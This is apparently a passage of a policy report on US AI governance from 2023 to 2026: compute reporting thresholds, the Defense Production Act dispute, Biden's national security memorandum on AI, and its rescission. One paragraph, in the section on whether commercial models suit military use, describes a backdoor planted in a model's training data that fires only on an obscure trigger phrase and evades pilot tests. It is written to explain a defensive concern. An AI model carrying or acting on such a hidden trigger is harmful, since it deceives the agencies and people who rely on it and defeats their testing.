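That is just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under it. The total also depends on how operations are counted. Engineers sometimes count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, which would halve the total and put the first model well below the threshold. Commerce later specified that companies should count the pair as two operations.

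For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. By the same formula, a model with 10 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Biden presumably chose the lower figure because a fairly small specialised model might still help someone design a pathogen.

The cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs use perhaps 40% of the theoretical maximum, so it would take about a month. In 2023 a company would have needed roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to build such a cluster.

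Almost a year after the order, Commerce still thought that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule was mainly aimed at the next generation of models. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as engineers learn to get the same ability from less computing power. Buchanan told Klein he expected the frontier to keep demanding more computing power while other developers reached older levels of ability with fewer chips. Biden tried to keep the thresholds useful by telling Commerce to update them regularly.

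### The survey and the draft rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing powerful AI models or planning to. The answers were confidential by law, so the public never learned what the labs had disclosed.

In September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, a company would have to email Commerce if it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or acquiring a large enough cluster, or planned to do either in the next six months. Commerce would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any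 further questions. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have to confirm this every quarter for seven more quarters.

Commerce kept the general threshold but changed some of the other technical conditions:

| Condition | Order, October 2023 | Draft rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ training operations | Left to a separate survey |
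| Cluster's maximum speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Speed of links between machines | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster's location | In a single data centre | No such condition |

The draft counted refining a model after its initial run as training, and it covered universities and individuals as well as companies. Few could afford to cross the thresholds. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies did so at the time, and that all the new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the survey. That is a small burden for businesses of this size. Companies that ignored the rule would risk civil and criminal penalties, according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

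Commerce's range of "between zero and 15" was oddly wide, given that the department had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. It may have been protecting confidential answers, or it may still have been unsure who was building what.

Buchanan later described the order to share test results as the closest the administration came to regulation. He evidently meant regulation of the labs, since the administration's export controls regulated the chip companies. He told Klein that the labs had promised to do safety testing and that the administration then required them to share the results. He said the labs "never knew that was coming" and that some were unhappy about it.

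Buchanan brought this up to rebut the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that suit its largest companies. If the labs did not know about the rule, they could hardly have asked for it. But he was defending his own record, and the labs had some general warning. In July the White House had announced that binding obligations would follow, and the companies' own commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them. The labs may well not have expected a demand under the DPA three months later.

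### The argument over the Defense Production Act

Biden had already used the DPA to increase vaccine production, relieve a shortage of baby formula and promote renewable energy (The Washington Times, 2024). Critics thought he misused the law with AI by using it to learn what companies were producing, rather than to get them to produce more.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) that "there's not a national emergency" on AI. Two months later Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked what the reporting rule had to do with defence production. According to the House hearing record, she called it "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general. She argued that AI was not a temporary emergency, so the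 new powers had no natural end. She also doubted that Commerce could keep the labs' secrets, since hackers had broken into its employees' email the previous year.

Some critics had a narrower complaint. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, accepted that Biden could order agencies to gather information and manage their own use of AI, but he objected to section 4.2 because it placed new obligations on private companies (*Chilson Testimony*, 2024). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, pointed out that concerns such as discrimination and job losses had driven the order as a whole, while the power to demand reports came from a Cold War defence law.

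The administration replied that AI's threat to national security justified using the DPA. In its draft rule, Commerce argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI and would need frontier models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know, Commerce said, which companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. It also had to prepare defence manufacturers for adversaries who might use the same technology to develop weapons. The DPA lets the president collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and Commerce already used this power to survey other industries.

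Rounds's objection is the weaker one. The DPA passages that Commerce relied on do not require an emergency, and they define national defence broadly enough to include homeland security. Biden did invoke a national emergency elsewhere in section 4.2, when he ordered new rules for American cloud companies whose foreign customers trained large models, but he did so under a different law. President Barack Obama had declared that emergency over cyberattacks in 2015.

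Mace's question about defence production is harder to answer. A single survey of who makes frontier models, and how well they protect them, looks much like Commerce's surveys of other industries, but a permanent duty to report future training plans and safety tests every quarter looks more like supervision of the labs. Commerce could connect each question to defence manufacturing, though some connections were looser than others. Whether a model is reliable enough to put in a missile system is plainly a question about defence production, while whether it could help a terrorist make a pathogen is a national security question that has less to do with what American factories can supply. No court ruled on the issue before the order was revoked.

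### What happened to the reporting duty

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to carry out the order by requiring quarterly reports from the labs, but had not finalized it. Once Trump revoked the order, the labs no longer had to expect that requirement.

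Trump did not repeal the DPA itself, and a later president could try to use it in the same way. Pentagon officials threatened to use it against Anthropic in 2026. Revoking the order also left the voluntary commitments in place, as Wang and colleagues noted. With the order gone, the federal government was again relying on promises, with no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see certain frontier models before their release. Officials had considered a 90-day review period but settled on a shorter one, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final text expressly ruled out requiring a licence or advance approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced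 Artificial Intelligence* described the order as an expansion of voluntary oversight. The order widened the government's access to finished models but did not restore the labs' duty to report what they planned to train.

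## The argument made in October 2024

In the executive order that told labs to report their training plans, Biden also told his staff to prepare a memorandum on AI and national security. They finished it a year later. On October 23, 2024, two senior officials described it to reporters, and the next day Sullivan presented it to officers, diplomats and intelligence staff at the National Defense University in Washington. Biden gave his own reasons in the memorandum's opening section.

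Some of the officials said that early strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space had directly inspired the memorandum, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. CSIS gave the example of NSC-68, which in 1950 recommended a massive build-up of nuclear and conventional arms. The government owned the nuclear programme at the time, so its own agencies could carry out much of that advice, whereas Biden's staff were writing about systems that belonged to companies. CSIS listed those companies among the memorandum's four main audiences.

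### Speed, uncertainty and private leadership

Sullivan took in turn the three features that he thought set AI apart: its speed, its uncertain path and its private leadership.

Sullivan illustrated the speed with proteins, whose shapes help scientists design medicines. By 2018 researchers had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of laboratory work. By 2022 Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions. Sullivan asked his audience to imagine the same pace in their own fields, and said a military use of AI could look fundamentally different in six weeks. The comparison slightly overstates the gain, because it sets measured structures against predicted ones. The example also shows how much a private company can depend on public science, since DeepMind trained its system on measured structures that scientists had put in a free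 archive the American government helped to fund.

The people Sullivan consulted disagreed about where AI was heading. Some thought it would keep improving exponentially and might bring one of the largest technological shifts in history within the decade. Others thought progress had stalled or soon would, and that the important work would be applying existing systems. Sullivan did not choose between these views. He said his job was to prepare the government for every outcome in that range.

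Sullivan then said that private leadership made this "even more difficult", but he did not explain why. The most likely reason is that officials had to predict the companies' decisions as well as the technology. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, could not be sure that an atomic bomb would work, but he knew what his laboratories were trying and could pay for a second method if he doubted the first. Sullivan had to guess what AI would make possible and also what a few companies would build, when they would release it and how much they would spend. Many of the people who could tell him had a financial stake in the answer.

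Private leadership also spares the government some of the risk of a wrong forecast, which Sullivan did not mention. A government that funds a technology's development has to commit money based on a forecast. If AI had stalled in 2025, investors would have taken most of the loss, and agencies could have bought whatever worked.

Biden was less neutral about the future than Sullivan. He wrote that nobody could predict technological change with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress showed "little sign of abating". He listed these forces as better algorithms, more efficient hardware, larger training datasets and industry's growing willingness to invest. Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, agreed and expected labs to train models with at least 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by 2030. That would require compute to grow almost fourfold every year from GPT-4's release in 2023.

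### The argument step by step

None of the officials set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from the speech, the press call and the memorandum's opening section, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier AI will soon matter a great deal to national security.
2. It is changing faster than earlier technologies did.
3. Nobody knows how far it will go, so the government must prepare for anything from a plateau to very rapid progress.
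4. Private companies lead its development and hold much of the computing power and expertise.
5. A government finds it harder to prepare for a technology that others are developing.
6. Rivals could gain a military advantage by adopting AI faster, even if American companies have better models.
7. The companies' success strengthens the United States, but their products could also harm it.

Therefore, the government should quickly put the companies' best models to use and help protect them from theft, while guarding against the harm AI could do.

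The officials stated nearly all of this openly. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) called the importance of frontier AI the memorandum's "fundamental premise". Sullivan only implied, though, the general claim that governments find it harder to prepare for technologies that others develop.

The list omits the history of earlier inventions because the conclusion does not depend on it. Sullivan said only that "many" earlier leaps had come out of public effort, and his advice would be just as good if several others had not. The history does help explain why agencies were unprepared. Michael Depp of CNAS noted that the government had funded or guided most of the technologies Biden named. He wrote that it had not done so with AI, so it would have to change how it engaged with technology.

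Sullivan conceded that the Pentagon had funded AI early on and that private leadership has benefits. Neither point weakens the argument, which is about who leads now. But after praising private leadership, he could hardly recommend that the government take over.

Several experts doubted that frontier AI was as important to defence as the officials assumed. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that Biden had not named any military uses that required the most advanced models. He thought these models' value for logistics and military decisions was still largely unproven, while smaller models had many uses in drones and other hardware. Bill Drexel of CNAS similarly wrote, in a collection of expert reactions published by the online law and policy journal Just Security, that many of the most transformative military uses of AI so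 far had little to do with frontier models.

If Bresnick and Drexel were right, the labs' lead mattered less, because the Pentagon could get much of what it needed from cheaper systems that more suppliers could make. That view was reasonable in 2024, but the White House's later efforts to get Anthropic's Mythos for federal agencies suggest that it has held up poorly in at least one field, cybersecurity.

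### The fear of strategic surprise

The officials worried that American companies would invent the technology and China's armed forces would make better use of it. Sullivan compared this to having the best team and losing because it never took the field. He thought the United States could lose advantages it had built up over decades, including in space and under the sea. DefenseScoop's *New White House directive prods DOD, intelligence agencies to move faster* reported further remarks at the university, in which he said the country had the world's best "latent capability" in AI. The problem was turning it into something soldiers, supply officers and intelligence analysts could use.

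Paul Scharre of CNAS wrote that the American lead did not amount to much if the best American labs were only 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors and the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI. With the figures most favourable to the United States, a two-year lead and a five-year delay, a Chinese lab would match an American model three years before the Pentagon started using it. China's armed forces would therefore be first to use such a system if they could adopt it in less than three years. With an 18-month lead and a ten-year delay, they would have eight and a half years.

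Scharre gave no estimate of how long China's armed forces take to adopt AI, and they may be slow too. Bresnick thought they had a particular reason to hurry, because their commanders make decisions centrally and may struggle to do so fast enough in a war. Some Chinese defence experts hope that AI can take over part of this work, though Bresnick added that relying on it too heavily would bring its own risks.

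### A "healthy tension" with the companies

Sullivan said the government had to both rely on the companies and guard against them, which he called a "healthy tension". American firms had given the country a lead that he wanted to extend, and they were competing with Chinese companies such as Huawei to supply digital services around the world. But the government also had to keep markets open, protect privacy and civil rights, make sure that advanced systems were safe, and stop people from using AI against the United States. He said officials could manage the tension if they were honest about it.

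The two aims can conflict. For instance, the country's lead came from a handful of large firms, and a government that wants open markets may not want those firms to grow more dominant. The White House acknowledged part of this in its fact sheet, where it warned against relying exclusively on "a small cohort of large firms" and said it wanted to give universities and small businesses more computing power for research.

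Sullivan's main answer was that safety would speed adoption. He argued that people are slow to try a system they doubt is reliable, and like Buchanan he gave the railways as an example. A senior official on the White House press call said that agencies experiment less when they do not know what the law allows, so a clear list of forbidden uses could encourage them to try the rest.

This argument is convincing for the government's own use of AI, since nervous officials will probably do more with AI if they have clear rules. It is less convincing for the labs, because a company that delays a model for a month to fix a dangerous flaw loses that month to its competitors, even if the delay makes an agency more confident. Sullivan did not say which aim should take priority when a safeguard slows a lab down.

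Other critics thought that he had overlooked the dangers of the government's own use of AI and that more government control would not by itself make AI safer. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had worked in Biden's White House, told Just Security that agencies would be using systems nobody fully understood in operations that were already secret. She noted that Biden had required reports to himself and his national security adviser but none to Congress. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union also objected to the lack of outside oversight.

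### Knowledge, influence and adoption

If private companies lead AI development, a government might know less about the technology, have less influence over it, or be slower to use it. Sullivan and his colleagues did not distinguish between these three disadvantages, but the evidence for each is different.

Officials knew less than the labs about what the labs were planning, but they had knowledge the labs lacked. Emelia Probasco of CSET wrote that technology companies were extremely knowledgeable about AI, while the government knew more about hostile states and terrorists. Withers wrote that the government holds much of the specialised information that could make a model more dangerous, so unclassified tests can reveal only so much about risks such as the spread of nuclear weapons. A lab might therefore release a dangerous model because it did not know what to look for. Vivek Chilukuri,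 also of CNAS, concluded that Washington and the leading labs needed a new form of "cogovernance" and should share more information.

Sullivan also would not have known whether AI was about to stall if the government had owned a lab, because even the people who ran the labs disagreed about that. He would have seen new results sooner, which is valuable, but much of his uncertainty was about things nobody knew.

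The case is stronger on influence. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, told Just Security that Biden's line about a shift outside government could be read as an admission of dependence on a handful of companies. He saw the government as "a facilitator, a coordinator, and a customer" that did not fundamentally command the technology. In *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security*, McKenzie (2024) took Sullivan to mean that the government owned little of the technology.

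But a government can influence an industry it does not own. Biden's officials already decided which AI chips and chipmaking machines companies could export, subsidised chip factories and could make it easier for foreign researchers to get visas. These powers affected where the labs found their staff and who else could buy the best chips. They had much less effect on what the labs built or when they released it, and Hendrix's description fitted those decisions best.

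Some of the limits on the president would have applied even if the government had been building the data centres itself. Sullivan said the country might need to add tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power within a few years to keep its lead. According to CSIS, the country could generate about 1,250 gigawatts in total at the time, and Congress and state and local governments held much of the authority over budgets and permits.

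Slow adoption is the hardest of the three to blame on private leadership. If anything, private leadership should speed adoption, because agencies can buy finished products instead of waiting for a laboratory to invent them. The delays came largely from the government's own procedures. Probasco wrote that the process for licensing generative AI was still too slow and that too few members of the armed forces had seen what it could do. CSIS noted that the obstacles Biden wanted to remove in hiring, contracting and security rules had been familiar for years, and that agencies had struggled to reform them.

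Private development did create one new difficulty for agencies, because companies had chosen the training data. Government lawyers had to decide whether a spy agency that acquired a commercial model was also "collecting" the information about Americans used to train it. If so, privacy rules written for wiretaps might apply. Savage reported in November 2024, in *Spy agency memo sets rules for artificial intelligence, Americans' private data*, that the lawyers had decided acquiring a model generally did not count as collecting that information. Joshua Geltzer, the National Security Council's top lawyer, told him they had worried that applying the rules when an agency acquired a model would severely inhibit experiments. The rules would apply if an analyst got new information about an American from the model and decided to keep it.

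The officials therefore began with the companies' lead in AI but mostly discussed the government's own habits. The memorandum could bind only agencies, so they had the most to offer on the government's adoption of AI, a problem to which the companies' lead had contributed least.

### Are commercial models fit for military use?

On the press call, Patrick Tucker of the news site Defense One questioned whether faster adoption was a good idea. He cited a new paper from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and asked about commercial tools that often generate false information, raise false alarms and may have been trained on Americans' personal data.

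In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued that officials had concentrated on whether AI might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon and had neglected how armed forces were already using it to watch people and choose targets. Commercial models learn from huge collections of web pages, which can include personal information and which an enemy can deliberately contaminate. Outsiders can also extract some of that training data by prompting a finished model. They concluded that it might be necessary to keep military systems entirely separate from commercial models.

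The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, also had doubts. She had said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases", according to Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024). The gravest examples that Khlaaf and colleagues gave were Israeli systems, such as Lavender, that helped to select targets in Gaza. These are indirect evidence because, as they acknowledged, the systems were not foundation models, the general-purpose kind that the labs sell. They used the examples to show what can happen when commanders trust error-prone predictions.

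One official told Tucker that the national security agencies were "acutely aware" of these concerns. According to the White House transcript, the official said that agencies must accredit a system, meaning formally approve it for a particular mission, before they use it. The official also said that agencies were starting with pilots and experiments, and that the White House would keep updating its rules. Biden had already moved to restrict the sale of Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. A second official said that the Energy Department and other agencies would carry out classified tests.

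This is a fair answer to the complaint about errors. An agency can approve a model for summarising reports but bar it from work on target lists, and a pilot will soon reveal frequent errors. The answer is weaker on contaminated data. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that appears at random once in every 10,000 uses. A pilot of 1,000 uses would miss it about 90% of the time. An attacker who had planted the flaw could make it even harder to find by having it respond only to a phrase that no tester would think of typing. Inspecting the training data might help, but an agency buying a commercial model would need the company's permission to see it.

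The alternative that Khlaaf and colleagues proposed had its own drawback. Savage reported that commercial systems apparently far surpassed anything the government could make. An agency that cut itself off from them would therefore have to do without the best general-purpose models or pay to develop its own. The officials preferred to buy commercial models and test them.

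## What the 2024 memorandum ordered agencies to do

Before agencies could buy and test the labs' models, they needed new contracts, secure computers and people who understood the technology. In the memorandum, Biden divided this work among them, usually with deadlines counted in days from October 24, 2024. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 mandatory tasks for bodies as different as the National Security Agency and the National Science Foundation. Divyansh Kaushik, a consultant on technology and security, told FedScoop that the memorandum took "a very, very broad view of national security".

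Biden gave orders only to agencies, although many of the tasks required help from companies. He put further orders in a classified annex. Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, after every published deadline had passed.

### Testing models before release

Biden made AISI the labs' main government contact for safety testing before and after a model's release. CSIS quoted a senior official who called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the institute. Until then AISI had mostly issued guidance, though it had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

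AISI had 180 days to "pursue" voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Testers had to assess each model for risks involving weapons, hacking and malicious behaviour, and check whether it could automate the development of other models with the same dangerous abilities. AISI would then tell the model's developer and the national security adviser what it had found and what might reduce the risk.

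The target was modest for an institute that already had agreements with two labs. AISI only had to pursue tests, "subject to private sector cooperation", so it could have complied by asking every lab, even if all of them refused. A lab that released five models in a year could have offered just one of them.

By the same date, AISI had to publish guidance for developers on measuring dangerous abilities, preventing misuse and checking that safeguards worked. The guidance had to cover social harms as well, such as using a model to harass or impersonate someone. AISI also had to develop or recommend ways of measuring models' general ability in science, mathematics, programming and reasoning. Officials could use these measures to track progress in the most advanced models even before anyone had identified a specific danger to test for.

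Other agencies had to send AISI the results of their own safety tests within 30 days of finishing them. After 270 days, and every year from then on, AISI had to report to the president on what the tests had found and whether the testing methods were adequate, since a poor test could miss a danger.

Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight tasks due within a year that AISI was fully or partly responsible for, and wrote that the institute lacked significant funding and staff. He also thought its role was unclear. Each agency, not AISI, was supposed to judge whether a model suited that agency's needs, but a company that lost a contract after an agency's test might still complain to AISI, its official contact in government.

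### Classified tests and the nuclear problem

AISI's tests were unclassified, but Biden also gave the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of how much a model could help with offensive hacking. He gave the Energy Department the same time to develop a way to test models for nuclear and radiological dangers, working mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear arsenal. The department had to complete its first evaluations within 180 days, and each one within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model.

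It is difficult for an ordinary AI company to test its models for knowledge of nuclear weapons. If a model proposes a design for part of a warhead, a tester without a clearance cannot tell whether it would work, because the facts needed to check it are restricted data, a category Congress created in 1946. The test questions are also sensitive, because an outsider could learn from them which details worry weapons designers, and even marking an answer wrong reveals some information.

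If a lab ran such a test on its own computers, its engineers could read the questions. A correct answer could also put restricted data on a commercial machine, even if nobody had leaked it, because such data is "born secret". It is safer to put the model on the government's classified computers and have cleared staff question it there.

That requires the lab to hand over a copy of its model weights, which may be the most valuable thing it owns. The lab will want to know who can use the copy, how they will protect it and when they will delete it. Biden therefore told the Energy Department to set up the technical and legal means to move models quickly and securely. The department also needed enough suitable chips in its secure facilities to run the models it received.

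Testers had to examine models as the labs supplied them and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of material. Someone who stole the weights could also fine-tune them, so testing only the supplied version might understate the danger. But a model fine-tuned on restricted data may absorb some of it, and the testers would then have to keep their copy secret.

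The 30-day limit applied only to the department. It began when NNSA had a model "at an appropriate classification level", so it never began if a lab didn't send one. The government's one possible source of leverage over a reluctant company was the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Biden asked the department to advise him every year on whether anything had to be done to prevent the disclosure of restricted data under the act. A lab whose public chatbot could produce warhead secrets might have had a legal problem under that act, which has no equivalent for biology.

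Biden set a slower schedule for tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Energy, Homeland Security and AISI had 210 days to produce a plan for classified tests, and Energy had 270 days to start a pilot project. The planners had to make sure that nobody mistook the tests for weapons development, because the United States has promised by treaty not to develop biological weapons, and testing how well an AI can plan an attack will produce some attack plans. The same problem does not arise with nuclear weapons, because the United States makes them openly.

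Some of the biological requirements did not depend on the AI labs. Several agencies had 240 days to support better tools for screening orders for synthetic DNA and orders to laboratories that customers run remotely. A company that refuses to make dangerous DNA protects the public whichever AI model the customer used, including a foreign one that AISI would never see.

### Protecting the labs from theft

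CSIS pointed out that it would make little sense to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models if China could steal them cheaply. In 2022, criminals had already broken into Nvidia and taken chip designs, source code, and the usernames and passwords of more than 71,000 employees. Biden listed other ways foreign governments obtain American research, including joint projects, investments and disloyal staff.

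The National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review the lists of spy agencies' priorities and recommend changes that would help the agencies spot foreign threats to AI companies and the chip industry. Sullivan expected this to bring "more resources and more personnel".

Within 180 days the intelligence office also had to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways for a foreign power to disrupt or compromise them. A critical point might be a factory whose product nobody else can make. Agencies then had to reduce those risks as far as the law allowed. Even a lab with excellent security is vulnerable through the other companies that supply its chips, buildings and software.

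Biden ordered the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to model weights, training methods or other knowledge that would help them build powerful AI. The president can block a deal on the committee's advice. Unlike AISI's test, this review was not optional for a lab that sold a stake to a foreign investor if the purchase fell under the committee's jurisdiction.

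The memorandum was vaguer about helping the labs themselves. According to Mondaq's summary, *The Biden Administration Issues National Security Memorandum on AI*, agencies had to give developers timely information about hackers and spies, and intelligence on rivals' operations against American AI companies became a "top-tier intelligence priority". In the published text, Biden ordered only a review of intelligence priorities, promised "appropriate Government assistance" when necessary, and told agencies to publish unclassified advice on security flaws. The stronger orders may be in the classified annex.

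The labs had promised in 2023 to protect unreleased model weights. Biden did not tell them to improve their security, and the memorandum added no way to check whether they were protecting the weights.

### Buying, hiring and computing

The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. The group had 210 days from the memorandum's date to send recommendations to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which oversees the government's purchasing rules. The council then had to "consider" proposing changes. Since significant changes to those rules normally go out for public comment, a start-up would probably not have noticed any difference until late 2025 or later, even if officials had met every deadline.

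The group had to look for ways to speed up purchases without dropping safety checks, and to help companies without experienced contracting teams compete. Traditional defence contractors employ people who know the government's forms and accounting rules, but a young AI company may not. Biden also wanted agencies to share systems where possible. Agencies that used the same approved model might not have to repeat the whole approval process.

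Agencies still had trouble learning from their AI purchases after the recommendations were due. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported on four of them, including the Defense and Homeland Security departments. Their officials were not prepared to share lessons from buying AI because agency policy did not require them to collect any. One agency could therefore negotiate good terms on testing or data rights without other agencies learning of them.

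Biden's staffing orders were mostly instructions to review and coordinate. Agencies had to revise their hiring policies, use faster security clearances where appropriate, and find training for existing employees within 120 days. The chief AI officers of 11 agencies had 45 days to form a coordination group, which had to set up a committee on recruiting experts.

He also told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use all their legal powers to bring foreign AI specialists to the United States quickly. This probably helped the labs more than the government, because foreigners generally cannot get security clearances. The order would have strengthened the country's position while concentrating more expertise outside government.

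The orders on computing were loose. When the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies built or renovated computing centres, they had to consider large-scale AI and, "where appropriate", design centres that could use frontier models. Biden did not set a number of chips, a date or a budget for these centres, and he did not order any agency to train its own frontier model. The Energy Department had 180 days to start a pilot project on combining computers and data in separate places at the scale that frontier AI requires.

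Biden relied on the National AI Research Resource to serve researchers outside government. It gives universities, non-profits and others access to computers and data, and had been running as a pilot since January 2024. Kyle Miller of CSET took the White House's enthusiasm as a sign that the pilot was working, but questioned whether it would get any new computers.

### Limits on the government's own use

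On the day Biden issued the memorandum, the White House also published rules for agencies, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework covered all AI in national security systems, including older and simpler kinds. Officials kept it separate from the memorandum partly so they could amend it more easily.

The rules banned nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to make the final decision on an asylum claim, or to remove humans from the actions needed to inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some bans added little because they only forbade agencies to use AI "unlawfully" in ways that were already illegal. Others depended on conditions. For example, an agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it had rigorously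 tested the system and had trained staff supervise it.

The framework classed a second group of uses as high-impact, such as identifying people in real time from their faces for military or police action, or labelling someone a suspected terrorist. From April 2025, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep humans accountable before using AI in these ways. If it couldn't inspect the data behind a commercial model, it had to get an adequate description of the data from the supplier. This gave agencies a reason to demand information that the labs had stopped publishing, though the framework did not require the labs to provide it.

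An agency's chief AI officer could waive these precautions for up to a year at a time, for instance if one of them created "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to the national security adviser within three days, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to publish the number of waivers every year. The bans could not be waived. An existing Pentagon directive continued to govern weapons that select targets on their own.

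### What the orders could compel

Most of the assignments were to hold meetings, write reports or review agency rules. The president can order agencies to do these things and can dismiss a political appointee who refuses. Many of the important assignments had qualifications such as "as appropriate" or "seek to", which left officials room to do very little. Biden also stated, as presidents usually do, that the memorandum created no rights that anyone could enforce in court. A lab or a citizen therefore could not sue an agency that ignored its deadline, and enforcement depended on whether the White House was still interested.

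Agencies needed the companies' consent to test the labs' models. Without it, even an agency that had built every facility Biden asked for could test only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models the government had made or bought. Cooperative labs would give officials access before release, but the government was likely to learn least about labs that had something to hide.

The memorandum built on Biden's 2023 executive order and used its definitions. After Trump revoked that order, officials could no longer rely on mandatory reports to learn which models to ask for.

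Several of the memorandum's aims required action by Congress. Biden could reassign people and money within limits, but he could not give AISI a larger budget or build many secure data centres without appropriations. He could speed up visa applications, but Congress set the caps on the main visa for skilled workers. A general power to block the release of a dangerous model would almost certainly have needed a new law.

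Biden told the White House chief of staff to "coordinate" faster permits and incentives for data centres, over which Congress and local governments held much of the authority. CSIS thought that giving the job to the chief of staff, and not only to the Energy Department, showed how much the White House cared about it.

AISI, Biden's main channel to the labs, was insecure for the same reason. The Commerce Department had created it without a specific act of Congress, so a later administration could change its name and purpose without one, as Trump's did in June 2025.

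### What happened to the deadlines

Biden left office on January 20, 2025. The published text contains 30 tasks with deadlines counted from the day he signed it, and only two fell due before he left:

| Days allowed | Due date | Number of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | November 23, 2024 | 1 | Working group on buying AI |
| 45 | December 8, 2024 | 1 | Coordination group of chief AI officers |
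| 90 | January 22, 2025 | 3 | Review of intelligence priorities |
| 120 | February 21, 2025 | 4 | NSA's classified hacking tests |
| 150 | March 23, 2025 | 2 | Security guidance for AI on national security systems |
| 180 | April 22, 2025 | 10 | AISI's tests of two models |
| 210 | May 22, 2025 | 2 | Recommendations on purchasing rules |
| 240 | June 21, 2025 | 1 | Tools for screening DNA orders |
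| 270 | July 21, 2025 | 4 | Agencies' progress reports to the president |
| 365 | October 24, 2025 | 1 | Joint report on sharing AI systems |
| 540 | April 17, 2026 | 1 | Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

AISI completed most of its best-known task, testing AI models, early. Before the end of 2024, it published results from pre-release tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Anthropic released its model two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so AISI must have tested that model before receiving the order.

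It is much harder to tell how many of the other deadlines agencies met. Biden asked for detailed progress reports to the president through the national security adviser, but did not require anyone to publish them. Shaw expected the White House to finish the review of intelligence priorities before the inauguration, but the result would have been secret.

Officials had reason to hesitate in early 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind, according to LegisTrack, a website that summarises federal measures. In March he cancelled another group of Biden's actions in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), but he did not rescind the AI memorandum.

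The memorandum was still in force in April 2025, when Joshua Geltzer, formerly the National Security Council's top lawyer, said on Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* that the national security agencies were in "wait and see mode". Ten tasks were due that month. An official could reasonably have carried out the uncontroversial ones, such as testing AI models for nuclear risks, and put off any that the new White House might dislike.

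Trump ended the uncertainty on June 5, 2026, by rescinding Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That guidance evidently includes the framework. Biden's orders had formally been in force for a little over 19 months.

An accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The first charge presumably refers to the memorandum's provisions on discrimination and bias, which did add work for agencies. The second does not fit the text. Biden had told the working group to make the market competitive and to give the government access to "a wide range of AI systems", although agencies may have come to rely on one company anyway.

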